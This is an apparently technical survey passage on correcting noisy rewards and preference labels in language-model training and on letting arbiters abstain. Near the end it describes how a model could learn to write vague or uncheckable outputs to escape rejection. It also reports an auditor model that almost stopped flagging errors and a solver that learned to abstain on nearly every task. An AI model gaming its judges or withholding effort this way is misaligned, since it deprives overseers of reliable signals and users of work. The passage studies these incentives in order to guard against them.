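Smoothing did slightly worse than no correction, while the other two losses did much better. Not all of the improvement came from handling flipped labels. On summaries with no added flips, Llama's win rate rose from 72.2 per cent with ordinary DPO to 86.3 per cent with the new loss. IPO, an alternative to DPO with a squared-error loss and no setting for the flip rate, did about as well, at 86.5 per cent.

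Wang and colleagues prove that a developer using the new loss can safely overestimate the flip rate, so a single high setting would work for cases with different error rates. They assume that every flip rate is below one half and that, without errors, everyone would prefer the same answer.

The 7 to 3 vote shows why the second assumption matters. If the vote reflects a real difference in taste and the labels contain no errors, the correct preference for A is 70 per cent. A developer who assumed a 20 per cent flip rate would estimate it at 83 per cent. At an assumed rate of 40 per cent, the loss would push the preference towards 100 per cent and treat three people's tastes as mistakes.

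### Correcting rewards in reinforcement learning

Similar corrections exist for a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose a backward and a forward correction. The backward correction changes the reward *r*, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection:

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

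For the reviewer who accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, J is 0.70. The reward is then 1.14 for an accepted answer and −0.29 for a rejected one. On average, right answers receive 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect reviewer. When J is small, the individual rewards become extreme. For example, if J is 0.1 and the false-positive rate is 40 per cent, they are 6 and −4.

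The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. One weighting that relies on this rate alone gives each accepted answer a weight equal to the rate and each rejected answer a weight equal to the rate minus 1. For this reviewer, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The average weight for right answers is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, whatever the false-positive rate. Wrong answers average −0.70, so training still discourages them. This weighting doesn't require dividing by J.

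Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small model. The correction therefore relies on the small model's judgments, which may also be wrong.

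El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found that simply inserting the backward formula into GRPO has no effect, because GRPO's group normalisation cancels any fixed shift or rescaling of the rewards. They therefore divided by an estimate of the standard deviation that correct rewards would have had, instead of the standard deviation of the observed rewards. They also tested the correction in Dr. GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

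To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20 per cent of the training questions and put errors into half of the correct answers, for instance by changing numbers or adding bugs to programs. They then checked which answers a reward model accepted. Because the errors were planted, this test could overstate how well the reward model catches the mistakes a policy makes naturally.

| Task and model | Reward model's false positives / false negatives | Accuracy without correction | With correction |
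|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Llama-3.2-1B | 2% / 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| School maths, Llama-3.2-1B | 22% / 32% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| School maths, Qwen3-0.6B | 2% / 39% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Programming, Qwen3-0.6B | 53% / 23% | 9.0% | 10.5% |

These results are for Dr. GRPO. In a test on a larger model, Qwen3-4B, artificial errors at a J of 0.70 lowered accuracy on harder maths from 52.2 to 39.5 per cent. The correction raised it to 45.2 per cent, recovering less than half of the loss even though the researchers knew the exact error rates.

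The limited recovery is unsurprising, because the correction adds no information about which verdicts were wrong. In Dr. GRPO, dividing every reward signal by the same J has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. That can help when the penalty holds the model too close to its starting point, but it also amplifies the noise.

Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0 per cent with artificial errors and the correction, compared with 65.7 per cent with perfect rewards. This is puzzling, because it isn't obvious why a correction that restores the right signal on average would outperform the signal itself. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also prevents overfitting. Differences between training runs could be part of the explanation.

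### Soft votes from a weak verifier

A developer can also use an unreliable verdict as one piece of evidence without letting it decide the label. Gupta and Joshi cite an example from *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026). The method trains a model on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and attempts that match it earn a reward. If the model usually makes the same mistake, training reinforces that mistake.

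Liao and colleagues added a small verifier model that writes a short program to recompute each answer. If the program's result matches, the answer counts as several votes instead of one. Five votes worked best in their main test. The method is soft only in how it weighs the evidence, since the final label is still a hard one.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and that 30 attempts answer 12 while 20 answer 15. The verifier confirms two of the first group and three of the second. If each confirmed attempt gets five votes and each unconfirmed attempt gets one, 12 wins by 38 votes to 32. Hard filtering, which discards every unconfirmed attempt, would choose 15 by three votes to two.

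The weighted vote beat majority voting on all 15 combinations of five models and three sets of maths problems. On the hardest set, AIME 2024, Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8 per cent with the weighted vote and 15.8 per cent with majority voting. Some of the other differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so the consistent improvement is stronger evidence than any single gain. Hard filtering with the same verifier was less reliable and could lower accuracy.

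According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25 to 39 per cent of the answers that the verifier confirmed were right. A verifier with such low precision can still be useful, because precision depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose 15 per cent of attempts are right, and a verifier confirms half of those and a fifth of the wrong ones. Only 31 per cent of the answers it confirms are right, but J is 0.30 and a confirmed answer is about twice as likely to be right as an unchecked one.

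An even weaker verifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, lowered the average score in a separate test from 15.7 to 14.3 per cent. It often copied the proposed answer into a program that only printed it, so its confirmation gave no evidence that the answer was correct. Some of its other programs didn't run.

Soft weighting can also improve a panel of judges. Li compared a full panel with its five most accurate judges, after using labelled cases to adjust the combined probabilities. On RewardBench 2, a set of response comparisons, the full panel of 174 reward models had less than half the loss of the best five, on a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Without the adjustment, dropping the weaker judges sometimes worked better. The method needs trusted labels, and Li tested it only for evaluation, so it may not work when a model is trained against the panel.

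### Errors that depend on the case

A developer who corrects for the same error rate in every case is assuming that the errors are random. The medical expert in the earlier example errs on 15 per cent of cases overall but on 78 per cent of questions about one drug. The table shows how much more reward right answers earn than wrong ones if the developer uses the overall rate throughout.

| Reward | Drug questions | All other questions |
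|---|---|---|
| Plain verdicts | −0.56 | 0.84 |
| Soft labels of 0.85 and 0.15 | −0.39 | 0.59 |
| Backward correction | −0.80 | 1.20 |

Soft labels multiply every difference by 0.70 and the backward correction divides it by 0.70, so neither can change its sign. Soft labels slow the learning of wrong doses, while the correction speeds it up, even though it is meant to repair the expert's errors. The preference losses have the same limit. If most labels for some kind of case favour the wrong answer, no single flip rate below one half can reverse that majority.

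A uniform correction is less dangerous if the error rate varies between cases but always stays below one half. Right answers still score higher than wrong ones in every case, though the correction will be too strong for some and too weak for others.

This explains why knowing the true error rate didn't help when Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction of Cai and colleagues. Half of their answer key consisted of the model's own wrong answers. That error rate is an average over the whole key, while the key for any particular question is either right or wrong. When it is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer and rewards one specific mistake.

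The forward correction also failed on human mistakes. When Zhu and Kang applied it to the uncorrected database queries, it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary training, and the resulting models were 5.1 to 16.3 per cent less accurate than models trained on the corrected examples. One model did significantly worse with the forward correction than without it.

Using a separate error rate for each kind of case would work in principle. For the drug questions, J is −0.56, so dividing by it reverses the rewards and restores the right order. But the developer would have to know which questions are affected and measure the expert's error rate on them, for example by reviewing a sample from each group more deeply. Once a review has shown that the expert is using an outdated dose, it is simpler to give the expert the current dose and correct the old labels.

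## Letting the final arbiter abstain

An arbiter who doubts a verdict could decline to give it. Lower tiers routinely abstain by passing the case up. For example, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends comparisons to a stronger AI judge when the reward model is uncertain about them. If that judge is also uncertain, there is no third tier to consult. A human expert at the top of a longer chain has no higher tier either, so most systems require a verdict.

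Research on abstention has mostly avoided this problem. According to *Learning To Help* (2024), "abstain" in earlier papers was either one more label or meant sending the case to a human expert or a perfect oracle.

### What to do with an undecided case

If the last tier may abstain, the developer has four main options:

- **Drop the case.** It leaves the dataset and has no effect on training.
- **Give it no reward.** *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes the usual verifier reward as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With only those two values, an undecided output earns the same as a wrong one.
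- **Hold it.** The case waits for a test result, a second expert or a later outcome.
- **Default to the cautious action.** The system blocks the payment or refuses the request, as if the arbiter had rejected it.

Holding a case works best when the arbiter can gather the missing evidence. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains an AI judge of computer-using agents to run further checks before it rules. A correct verdict gets a higher reward if the judge reached it without further checks, and a wrong verdict gets a larger penalty if the judge skipped them. This teaches the judge to investigate when it is unsure and to stop when it has enough evidence.

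### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, published in 1970, sets out when to abstain. If a mistake costs 1 and an abstention costs *c*, the arbiter should abstain whenever the chance of a mistake is greater than *c*. With *p* as the probability that an output is right, this means:

- accept if p > 1 − c
- reject if p < c
- abstain otherwise

The model judge in the opening example ruled only when it was at least 80 per cent sure, so it was applying a *c* of 0.2. The arbiter doesn't need a precise probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once *p* is known to exceed 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps with human experts, who may find it easier to say whether they are "at least 80 per cent sure" than to give an exact figure.

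If the penalty for abstaining, *c*, is 0.5 or more and the penalty for a wrong verdict is 1, the arbiter should never abstain, because the likelier of two verdicts is wrong at most half the time. The thresholds also move when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 10 for approving a wrong drug dose, 1 for rejecting a right one and 0.5 for abstaining. The arbiter should then approve a dose only if it is more than 95 per cent likely to be right, reject it if it is less than 50 per cent likely to be right, and abstain otherwise.

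### Abstaining on 80 of 200 cases

Suppose an expert reviews 200 escalated outputs, half of them right, and misjudges 20 per cent of each half, which makes 40 wrong verdicts. Now suppose the expert instead abstains on the hardest 80 cases, which contain 32 of those mistakes. The table assumes that the abstentions and the mistakes divide equally between right and wrong outputs.

| Treatment of the hardest 80 | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Youden's J |
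|---|---|---|---|
| The expert rules on them | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.60 |
| The developer drops them | 56 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 0.87 |
| The developer gives them no reward | 56 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.52 |

If the expert abstains on the 80 cases, the error rate falls from 20 per cent overall to 6.7 per cent on the remaining cases, which make up 60 per cent of the total. The expert would have been wrong on 40 per cent of the dropped cases, so by Chow's rule abstaining on them is worthwhile if an abstention is less than 0.4 times as bad as a mistake.

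A developer who lets the expert arbiter abstain but records each abstention as zero reward gets a weaker training signal than one who makes the arbiter guess. Recording zeros prevents 16 wrong acceptances but adds 24 wrong rejections, so J falls to 0.52.

### What training loses

The expert's guesses on the 80 hard cases have a J of only 0.20, so they contain little information. For closely matched outputs, it takes 1 / J² noisy labels to replace one clean label, as with flipped preferences. The 80 guesses are therefore worth about three clean labels, and the other 120 verdicts are worth about 90. Pooling all 200 with equal weight is worth only 72, because the guesses dilute the better verdicts. If the model learned the same thing from every case, the developer should drop the hard ones.

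But a model may learn things from hard cases that it doesn't learn from easy ones. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained models on a tenth of a set of school maths problems, chosen by how often the model solved them before training. Training on the hardest tenth raised the accuracy of three models by 34 to 39 percentage points, while training on the easiest tenth raised it by 3 to 15. They used GRPO, a method in which a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts succeed, and the models soon solved the easy problems every time. A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, which started out much weaker, gained 40 points from the hardest tenth and 37 from the easiest.

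Lessons from easy cases also transfer poorly to hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted the questions in six datasets into ten difficulty levels, based on the results of thousands of models. They then trained models on one level at a time. The models improved most on neighbouring levels, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Sometimes a model did worse on a distant level than it had before training.

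Neither experiment shows exactly how much a developer would lose by letting the arbiter abstain. Both measured how hard problems were for models, but an arbiter drops cases that are hard to judge, which may be different ones. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little correlation with how hard questions were for models. Pikus and colleagues also had an answer key for their hard problems. In the example above, 32 of the 80 hard cases the developer would lose have wrong labels, so the loss is smaller than if all 80 labels were correct.

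Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that training without the hardest preference pairs raised win rates by 9 to 16 per cent compared with ordinary DPO. They measured a pair's difficulty by how badly a model trained on other pairs predicted the recorded preference. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to keep was 64 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model.

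Wrong labels could explain part of the gain from dropping hard pairs. Gao and colleagues doubt that they were the main problem, because flipping the labels on the hardest 40 per cent of pairs didn't help. But flipping a group of labels improves it only if more than half are wrong. In the example above, 40 per cent of the expert's hard verdicts are wrong, so flipping all the hard verdicts would raise that to 60 per cent.

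A developer can keep some hard cases without accepting the expert's guesses. Suppose a slower and better panel reviews a random 20 of the 80 undecided cases. Each of the 20 can then count four times in training, so the hard cases keep their original share of the data. The result is noisier than 80 good labels would be. Using soft labels takes less work, but it can't correct a wrong guess.

### Outputs that nobody can judge

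Abstention also gives a model a new way to avoid rejection. If the arbiter abstains on outputs that are long, vague or impossible to check, a model may learn to write such outputs.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO answers a question eight times. The arbiter accepts one answer, rejects five and abstains on two, which the developer drops. The accepted answer has an advantage of +2.24 and each rejected one −0.45. The dropped answers have no effect, as if their advantage were 0. If the model can tell during an attempt that it is probably going wrong, it does better by making the answer undecidable than by finishing it clearly.

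A middle reward for undecided outputs would make this worse. *TIAR* (2026) analyses models that may abstain from answering, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward whenever the model has less than a 50 per cent chance of being right. If an arbiter's "undecided" also earned 0, a model would gain by being unclear whenever it expected that the arbiter was more likely to reject a clear answer than to accept it.

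Giving undecided outputs the same reward as rejected ones removes the incentive, but it also penalizes correct answers that are hard to judge, which returns J to 0.52. All of this is inferred from the reward formulas, and models may find it difficult to learn in practice. A developer can watch for it by tracking the arbiter's abstention rate during training, where a rise on questions of unchanged difficulty would be a warning sign.

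### A solver, an auditor and a noisy judge

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, propose a design in which the model can openly abstain, so it has less reason to be obscure. The judge at the top can be a person, a debate or another evaluator, and may make mistakes. Each question goes through these steps:

1. The solver, the model in training, either answers or abstains. An abstention is an outcome with its own score and doesn't go to the judge.
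2. A second model, the auditor, flags answers it thinks are wrong.
3. The judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the others. Neither model knows in advance which unflagged answers the judge will see.
4. The rewards depend only on the flag and the judge's verdict. If the judge didn't review an answer, the developer doesn't record it as verified.

The last rule matters because it is easy to mistake the lack of a verdict for approval. Suppose the auditor flags 300 of 1,000 answers and the judge rejects 240 of them. The judge also reviews 70 of the 700 unflagged answers and rejects 7. If the developer counted every unreviewed answer as right, about 25 per cent of the answers would appear wrong. Agarwal and colleagues instead weight each verdict by 1 divided by the chance of review. Unflagged answers had a 1 in 10 chance of review, so the 7 rejections count as 70 and the estimate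 rises to 31 per cent.

That figure is the share of answers the judge would reject, which may differ from the share that are wrong. The weighting also can't correct for the judge's own abstentions. It works because the developer chose the chance of review, but if the judge never rules on some kind of case, the chance of a verdict is zero and there are no verdicts to weight.

A judge that is better than chance doesn't guarantee a useful signal either. Suppose the judge rejects 80 per cent of the wrong answers it sees and 20 per cent of the right ones. If the auditor mistakenly flags 50 per cent of the right answers for the judge and only 10 per cent of the wrong ones, a right answer has a 10 per cent chance of rejection and a wrong one 8 per cent. The solver then gets slightly more reward on average for wrong answers.

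### The coding experiment

Agarwal and colleagues have not tested the full design with a noisy judge. Their experiment used programming tasks, with test programs as the arbiter. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, served as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor tried to write a test that the program would fail. During training, a controller switched between eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently produced the best results. It scored a correct program at 1, an abstention at 0.1 and an undetected wrong program at −1.

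A wrong program that the solver submits counts as a hallucination. After training, hallucinations made up 28.6 per cent of all samples, compared with 59.8 per cent for the best of the main baselines, which trained the same two models with one fixed set of rewards. This is a relative reduction of 52 per cent. Each method had a single training run.

Most of the reduction seems to have come from answering less often. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt every task, it failed 58 per cent of them, close to the baseline's rate. But it failed 86 per cent of the tasks on which it would normally have abstained, so most of its abstentions avoided a wrong answer. These figures imply that it abstained on about a third of tasks and lost correct programs on about 5 per cent of all tasks by doing so.

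On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer and harder problems, the solver abstained much more often than the baselines. Its hallucination rate was 57 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a baseline with simple right-or-wrong rewards. But it solved fewer problems than that baseline, and its total score on the researchers' own scale was lower.

In one variant, Agarwal and colleagues trained only the solver, with no auditor, and gave it a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong program. The solver learned to abstain on 97.5 per cent of the validation tasks and on all 400 LiveCodeBench problems. The main solver-only baseline, which got no reward for abstaining, did not collapse in this way.

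GRPO's group normalisation may explain this collapse. If seven attempts fail and one abstains, dividing by the small standard deviation of their rewards gives the abstention an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct program would have received. Training on hard tasks would therefore reinforce abstention as strongly as it could reinforce success. Once all eight attempts abstain, their rewards are equal and the solver gets no signal to try again. The size of the reward can't explain the collapse, because a solver that maximised its expected reward would abstain only when its chance of success was below 10 per cent, and the untrained model was wrong on only about 62 per cent of samples.

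*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

An overseer can also stop flagging errors. In the baseline with fixed rewards, the auditor lost 1 for a false alarm and nothing for declining to flag a wrong program. Midway through training, it declined 99.7 per cent of the time. A human arbiter who is penalised for wrong verdicts but not for abstentions would have a similar incentive to abstain.

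### Errors the arbiter doesn't suspect

The gain in the 200-case example depends on the expert being more likely to abstain on cases they would have got wrong. Abstaining on 80 cases at random would have removed about 16 mistakes and left the error rate on the rest at 20 per cent.

For AI judges, uncertainty is a moderately good guide to which verdicts are wrong. Ba and colleagues measured how often their risk score ranked a wrong verdict by a panel of AI judges above a right one. It did so 70 per cent of the time on Chatbot Arena and 79 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure for the expert in the example is 75 per cent, which is realistic by this standard. Keeping only the half of the MMLU verdicts with the lowest risk scores cut the error rate from 23 to 6 per cent. On LLMEval², which has only 200 items, the same method cut it only from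 21 to 16 per cent.

The evidence on people is mixed. Confidence after discussion was a useful guide in the TASTE study, but Recchia et al. and Grunde-McLaughlin et al. found misplaced confidence among people who had missed a model's errors. Confidence may be least reliable when a reviewer has already seen a plausible answer, as a final arbiter normally has.

Systematic errors are the hardest to catch through abstention. The medical expert, for example, misjudges 78 per cent of questions about one drug because of an outdated dose. In 1,000 cases, the expert makes 78 mistakes on the 100 drug questions and 72 on the other 900. Suppose the expert abstains on 200 of the others, which contain 60 mistakes, but feels sure about the drug and answers all 100 drug questions. The error rate on answered cases falls from 15 to 11 per cent. Drug questions now account for 87 per cent of the remaining mistakes,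 up from 52 per cent. J on those questions is still −0.56, so the model would learn the wrong dose despite the lower overall error rate.

Adjusting the threshold helps if the arbiter is overconfident in a known direction. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If an arbiter is too sure of approvals but not of rejections, the developer could set a stricter threshold for approvals. The developer would need some cases with trusted answers to set it.

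Another approach is to let a separate filter, rather than the arbiter, decide when to abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the available information doesn't settle the answer, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything the model has seen. A separate filter can detect novelty without using the model's confidence. For the medical expert, such a filter could hold back every question about a drug whose guidance has changed since the expert last trained. It would catch the outdated dose, but only if somebody had thought to check for changes in guidance.

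### Abstaining in use and in training

In a system already in use, an undecided case still affects someone, such as a patient waiting for a dose or a customer who can't make a payment. Defaulting to refusal in the 200-case example would cut wrong approvals from 20 to 4 and raise wrong refusals from 20 to 44. This reduces total harm if a wrong approval does more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrong refusal. This default would probably suit a bank transfer to an unknown account, but not an emergency treatment, where refusing may be more dangerous.

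Dropping a case during training harms nobody at the time, and a developer with plenty of similar examples loses almost nothing. The harm comes later, if the model encounters the kind of case that the arbiter always skipped. So *c* should be low for common cases and high for rare ones, even when the arbiter is equally unsure about both.

Systems that learn while in use face both problems. Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade adjusts its thresholds using the expert's answers to escalated questions. If the expert could abstain, the cascade would learn when to escalate only from the questions the expert answered. It could record a penalty for each abstention so that it didn't treat the undecided questions as resolved.
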